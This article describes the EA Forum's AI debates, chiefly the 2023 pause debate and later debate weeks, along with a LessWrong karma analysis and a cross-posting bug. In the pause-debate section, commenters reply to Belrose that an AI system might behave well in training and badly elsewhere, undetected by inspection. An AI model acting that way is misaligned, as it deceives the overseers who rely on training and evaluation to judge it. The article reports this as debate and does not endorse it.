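Hazem, the author who could no longer use this tool after the move to the new codebase, had got stuck at the login step. On 3 August 2026 he reported under Etherington's announcement that the login button produced an error in two browsers. He asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to investigate. It found that the button requests a login token, a short code that lets one site confirm a user's identity to the other, and that the Forum was returning a "page not found" error instead. The same request got a valid response when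 sent with a setting that bypassed the new site, which is good evidence that the new site was intercepting the request.

The model's suggested fix was to add one line to the list of requests that go to the old site. Etherington had replied to several earlier bug reports in the thread that the bugs should now be fixed, but Hazem's report has no reply. It is unclear whether cross-posting works again.

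### How the two audiences vote

Cross-posts make it possible to compare the sites' tastes, since both sets of readers vote on the same text. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, collected 189 posts that authors had published with the tool between 6 March and 29 September 2025. He sorted them into six categories, three of them on AI safety, and fitted this equation:

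LessWrong karma = b × EA Forum karma

Each category has its own value of b. If b is 1.5, a post with 100 karma on the EA Forum should get about 150 on LessWrong.

| Category | Posts | b |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: risks, scenarios and anything not listed below | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: advice, hiring and other practical posts | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 0.80 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
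| Choosing between causes and maximising good | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 0.34 |

Kniejski writes that posts on AI risks and scenarios had the strongest relationship, but his table gives productivity and rationality a slightly higher value. The differences between categories matter more than whether a value is above or below 1, which depends partly on how many people vote on each site. For the same EA Forum karma, a post about AI risks got more than four times as much LessWrong karma as one about another cause. Within AI safety, LessWrong's voters favored arguments about risk over news and practical posts. This fits the usual division of subjects between the sites.

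The values are rough, though. Kniejski says that outliers seem to influence them heavily, and the method makes this worse. He assumed that a post with no karma on one site would have none on the other, so the standard way of fitting the line gives

b = Σxy / Σx²

where x is a post's EA Forum karma and y its LessWrong karma. This is an average of the posts' individual ratios, y/x, in which each post's weight is the square of its EA Forum karma. A post with 243 karma therefore counts nearly 24 times as much as one with 50. The sample contained just such a post, an announcement of a video series by 80,000 Hours, which got 243 karma on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong. Even the lowest of the three AI safety values would have predicted about 194. The model does badly on McAleese's post too, if one treats it as factual: it predicts 62 karma on LessWrong, and the post got 30.

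The model explains 59.4% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but Kniejski warns that this statistic means little for a line forced through zero. He also used EA Forum karma as a stand-in for quality, although it partly reflects which topics interest that site's readers. A post on choosing between causes may have a low value of b because EA Forum readers especially like the subject. Authors also choose which posts to put on both sites, so the sample leaves out posts they thought only one audience would want, and these figures probably understate how much the two sites' tastes differ.

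## What have its main AI debates argued, and did they change anything?

The Forum's best-known AI debates have been about how much attention AI deserves, whether to campaign for a pause in its development, and whether preventing extinction matters more than improving the future. Some participants say they changed their minds, but grants, career choices or laws that resulted from the debates are much harder to find.

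### Three early posts

From 2016 to 2021, a user called Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities. Larks read the research each organisation had put out that year, weighed it against the organisation's budget, and chose where to donate. In several years Larks wrote the choice in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusion first. The method could judge only published work, which became a serious limitation in 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest groups, decided to keep most of its new research private.

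Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned how well the movement had argued its case in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk that appeared on the Forum in 2019. He accepted that AI would probably change the world a great deal, but this doesn't show that people today can do much to affect the outcome. He also thought the more specific arguments about accidents and misaligned systems had received too little scrutiny. The usual reply is that even a modest chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies a lot of work when few others are doing it. Garfinkel wanted people to write the arguments out properly and test them, not to stop working on the problem.

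Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at the same institute, argued for policy research in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). Nobody knew which decisions about AI would matter most, so he thought research would do the most good by building a field of experts who could advise on those decisions when they came. The 2025 series about "orphaned policies" in effect replied to him, estimating that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and arguing that this ratio was backwards. It held that the central problem was AI companies' bad incentives, which experts already understood fairly well but could change only with political effort.

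### The pause debate of 2023

The choice between research and campaigning had already come up in September 2023, when Ben West of CEA invited eleven people to debate the value of campaigning for a pause in AI development. About 30,000 people had signed an open letter from that March calling for a six-month pause. Three essays appeared on 16 September, and the rest followed at about one a day. Readers could comment and write their own essays, but there was no poll. The event produced 29 posts, 17 of which passed 50 karma.

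No participant would defend the six-month pause proposed in the letter. Most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big model. Some participants preferred to pause later, just before systems became dangerous. Others wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator, or a complete stop until somebody could show that it was safe to continue.

Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI companies, made the most popular case for a pause. She wanted companies worldwide to stop developing the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. She thought companies should have to prove that a new system is safe, whereas currently critics have to prove that it is dangerous. A halt seemed enforceable because only a few companies could afford to train such models, and they depended heavily on chips from one firm, Nvidia. Polls that year found that 51%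 to 61% of American adults favoured a pause, depending on the survey and wording.

Much of Elmore's essay is about how to campaign. AI safety specialists had mostly worked from the inside, by taking jobs at AI companies or advising officials. Elmore came from animal advocacy, where protests make companies more willing to negotiate with moderate groups, and she expected the same to happen with AI. She also thought "Pause AI" was a demand the public could understand and politicians couldn't easily twist into something harmful. She opposed waiting until AI was almost dangerous, because nobody knows where that point is or how long a campaign would take to succeed.

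Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, made the opposite case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that researchers learn to control AI by testing their ideas on strong models and correcting what goes wrong, so a pause would hold them back by confining them to systems no better than GPT-4. Her evidence was the period before 2020, when the field, without capable models to study, produced theories that she considers mostly irrelevant and sometimes misleading.

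She also thought that a pause would end badly, because chips would go on improving while training stopped. If their performance for the price doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, then over t years it grows by a factor of

2^(t/2.5)

which is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. Companies could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended, so AI might advance in one jump that left no time to correct mistakes. Meanwhile, research would move to illegal laboratories and to countries outside the agreement, where safety would count for less. Belrose thought a truly global pause was unlikely, and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

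Elmore accepted that a sudden jump was the main danger of a pause, but she thought governments could reduce that danger by raising the permitted amount of computing power on a schedule. Belrose doubted that real governments would carry out such a careful plan. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how politicians would respond to a simple demand. Elmore expected even a rough pause to do some good, while Belrose expected it to be worse than no pause.

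They also differed over how hard it is to make AI safe. Belrose pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts those numbers to improve the system's performance. She expected training to remove any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the system perform well. Commenters replied that a system might behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and that researchers couldn't yet tell such a system from a safe one by looking inside.

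This is a serious gap in Belrose's argument, since training does not directly remove a tendency that never affects the score. She has to rely on her further claims that training favours the simplest solution that works, and that language models continue to behave well in new situations.

The EA Forum's list of posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, shows that Elmore's essay received the most points (263) and Belrose's the most comments (167). Outside the thread under Belrose's essay, participants engaged with one another surprisingly little. But David Manheim, who had written the opening overview of what a pause might involve, changed his mind on several points. An exchange about nuclear weapons convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Belrose persuaded him that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who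 expect alignment to go well tend to oppose a pause, and he hoped that evidence would eventually bring the sides together.

### Existential Choices Debate Week

From 2024, Tremlett built debates around a poll, partly to get people to answer one another. A banner on the home page shows a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". Users place their picture on the line and can attach a comment. Since the second debate, the software has also copied the comments into a discussion thread.

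Existential Choices Debate Week, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, debated the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of ..." Tremlett explained in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* that "on the margin" meant asking where the next talented person or uncommitted funder would do the most good. "Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. Work to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a future full of suffering counted as increasing the value of the future.

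The poll drew 370 voters, about a third fewer than either debate week in 2024. According to *Propose a debate topic, I'll run one*, the statements debated in those weeks were that "AI welfare should be an EA priority" and that an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. The table's last column covers the week of the event and the two weeks after it.

| Debate week | Voters | Posts | Posts above 50 karma | Comments | Share of time spent on the Forum |
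|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare, July 2024 | 559 | 29 | 7 | 221 | 4.9% |
| Animal welfare or global health, October 2024 | 564 | 25 | 17 | 814 | 17.8% |
| Existential choices, March 2025 | 370 | 14 | 3 | 457 | 4.1% |

The announced definition of extinction caused a lot of trouble. If an AI killed everyone and then ran the planet, that wouldn't count as extinction, because the AI is intelligent life from Earth. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, warned that most AI safety work would therefore count as improving the future, and that few people who understood the statement properly would agree with it.

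Voters read the statement in different ways. One disagreed with it because he thought work on AI risk mostly improved the future and deserved the most attention. Another ignored the definition, counted an AI takeover as extinction, and voted "fairly strongly agree". Both probably wanted more work on AI risk, but they voted on opposite sides. Tremlett considered a commenter's proposal to reword the statement, but kept the original because people were already writing essays about it.

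*Best of: Existential Choices Week* shows the final vote but gives no average or breakdown in the text. Commenters in the discussion thread took positions across most of the scale. People who agreed with the statement often argued that extinction is permanent, that they knew of no reliable way to improve the distant future, and that later generations could work on that if humanity survives. Many who disagreed feared that the future would contain vast suffering among farmed animals or conscious machines. Others thought complete extinction was too unlikely to take priority.

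Estimates of the risk of extinction differed widely. One commenter put it at around 1% this century, while another thought it was more than 50% within five years. They may have meant different things by "extinction".

Some people changed their positions during the week. One felt "much more uncertain" after reading the other side's arguments, and another disagreed less strongly after a discussion of whether humans who lose control to AI would eventually die out. Others corrected their votes because they had misread the statement. For a time, a bug also changed the position shown beside everyone's comments whenever anyone voted again.

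EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* lists 175 comments on the main thread and 154 on a live session with MacAskill and other experts, together nearly three quarters of the total. The essays drew far fewer. MacAskill's essay on moral error as a risk to the future scored 103 points but received only three comments.

The user jackva had liked several earlier debate weeks but called this one "plausibly counterproductive" in *jackva's Quick takes*. Jackva argued that settling the question would change little, because few projects clearly serve one of the two aims and not the other. A public argument about trading off extinction against other goals could also alienate people the movement needs as allies. Tremlett replied that AI safety is a wide field, and that the distinction could matter to someone choosing a career or deciding what to fund.

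### Debates in 2026

In February 2026, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and another of the movement's founders, posted a series on the costs of AI scaling on the Forum. He argued that companies increasingly get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task. This adds to the cost of every use, whereas a company pays to train a model only once. He also asked whether the cost of running AI agents was rising as fast as the length of the tasks they could finish. If it is, agents may be able to do a job long before they can do it more cheaply than a person. But the price of a given level of ability tends to fall, so the delay could be short.

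AGI & Animals Debate Week followed from 23 to 29 March. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The debate topic had come third in a vote by Forum users. Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, reminded them that CEA had reserved the right to overrule the vote for legal or practical reasons.

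The EA Forum page for the event gives the statement as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* had included "probably", arguing that nobody should agree with the claim without that qualifier, and suggested reading it as 70%.

Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 30%, even if things go well for people. He thought the most likely way of aligning AI would lock in present human values, which permit a great deal of animal suffering. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities argued that AGI would not automatically replace farmed meat with meat grown from cells, because regulators, politicians and customers could each obstruct the change. Aidan Kankyoku put the chance of a good outcome at around 70%, but thought this was too low to justify neglecting animals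 when designing AI.

Jim Buhler was agnostic about whether the effect on animals would be good or bad, and he voted 0% to express his view that nobody has good grounds for believing the statement. His vote looked like the most pessimistic position on the board. Users had complained during Existential Choices that a single line couldn't represent their views. On 1 April 2026, Tremlett announced "n-dimensional debate sliders", apparently as an April Fools' joke.

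The discussion thread for AGI & Animals reached 85 comments. Tremlett's thread for *AI 2040: Plan A*, opened on 10 July, had only five comments and 11 points by the autumn. The pause question has also drawn less attention lately. The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page includes a user's September 2026 link to *We Must Pace The Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic head Dario Amodei. The link had 25 points and two comments.

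Elmore's dispute with the insiders continues outside the Forum. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some activists want to copy the climate movement's broad public appeal, while others in the field disagree. The article appeared shortly after a threat, purportedly from an activist, put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown.

### Did the debates change minds, money or careers?

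The clearest figure for changed minds comes from the 2024 debate on AI welfare. *AI Welfare Debate Week Retrospective* reports that 53 people, just under a tenth of the voters, moved by at least a quarter of the scale, against a target of 25. Some of them may have been correcting a misreading, as people did in the Existential Choices thread, and a vote during the event can't show whether a change of mind lasted.

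In a May 2025 review of his events, Tremlett called the debate weeks very successful. He judged them mainly by votes, posts, comments and reading time, which measure activity more than persuasion. The debate on animal welfare and global health drew far more comments and reading time than the two that dealt largely with AI. It had about as many voters as the AI welfare debate, and slightly fewer posts. Tremlett wanted future debates to cover topics people could change their minds about, even if that meant less engagement.

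The best evidence of the Forum's effect on donations comes from its yearly fundraising season, which covers every cause. In 2024, donors put about $15,000 into a shared fund, and 485 users voted on which charities should receive it. CEA estimated that the publicity brought those charities another $74,000 to $85,000. The previous year's season had cost $30,000 to $35,000 to run, mostly in staff time, and Tremlett expected the 2024 cost to be similar or slightly lower.

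One voter in these elections made the campaign group PauseAI their top choice, but worried that the results would reflect which charities had mobilised the most supporters. The totals don't link any donation to an argument about AI. Toby Tremlett dropped the election in 2026, which he said left more room for conversations about funding. He planned another debate week from 30 November.

Effects on careers are no easier to trace. Elmore moved into AI work to campaign for a pause, but she made that choice before the Forum's debate, so the debate didn't cause it.

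The people who make the largest decisions may also do much of their arguing in private, and it is hard for Forum users to change a funder's mind if they don't know its reasons. On LessWrong, a user told staff at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, that outsiders could see it wasn't funding some of the main groups campaigning to the public, but didn't know why. An employee, speaking personally, conceded that the organisation had published less of its thinking than would be ideal.

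Some users think certain subjects should stay private. In the Existential Choices thread, one pointed out that if utilitarians captured an extra 5% of the universe for their own aims, everyone else would have 5% less. He was afraid of teaching other groups to think that way, and thought much of this work should be done in private.

### Criticism from outside

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Together, they say, these activities sustain a community with shared moral convictions and shared ideas about what counts as knowledge, and its members carry those ideas into companies, universities and government. On this account, a lively argument on the Forum can still leave the community's basic assumptions unchanged.

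The pause debate gives this criticism some support. Most of the named participants worked for AI safety or AI research groups, and they generally agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Posts about people outside these groups got low scores. One about other communities that want to stop large technology companies from building unsafe AI got 28 points, and one about trade unions got 7. The scores may reflect the quality of the posts or how well readers knew the authors.

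Still, Belrose got 141 points for challenging much of the community's thinking about alignment, so voters did reward some dissent. A lack of expertise was more obvious. A long-time reader registered an account to call the debate's posts "legally naive" because none of them mentioned the First Amendment or *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an American case about whether computer code is protected speech. In reply, another user invited the reader to write a post about it.
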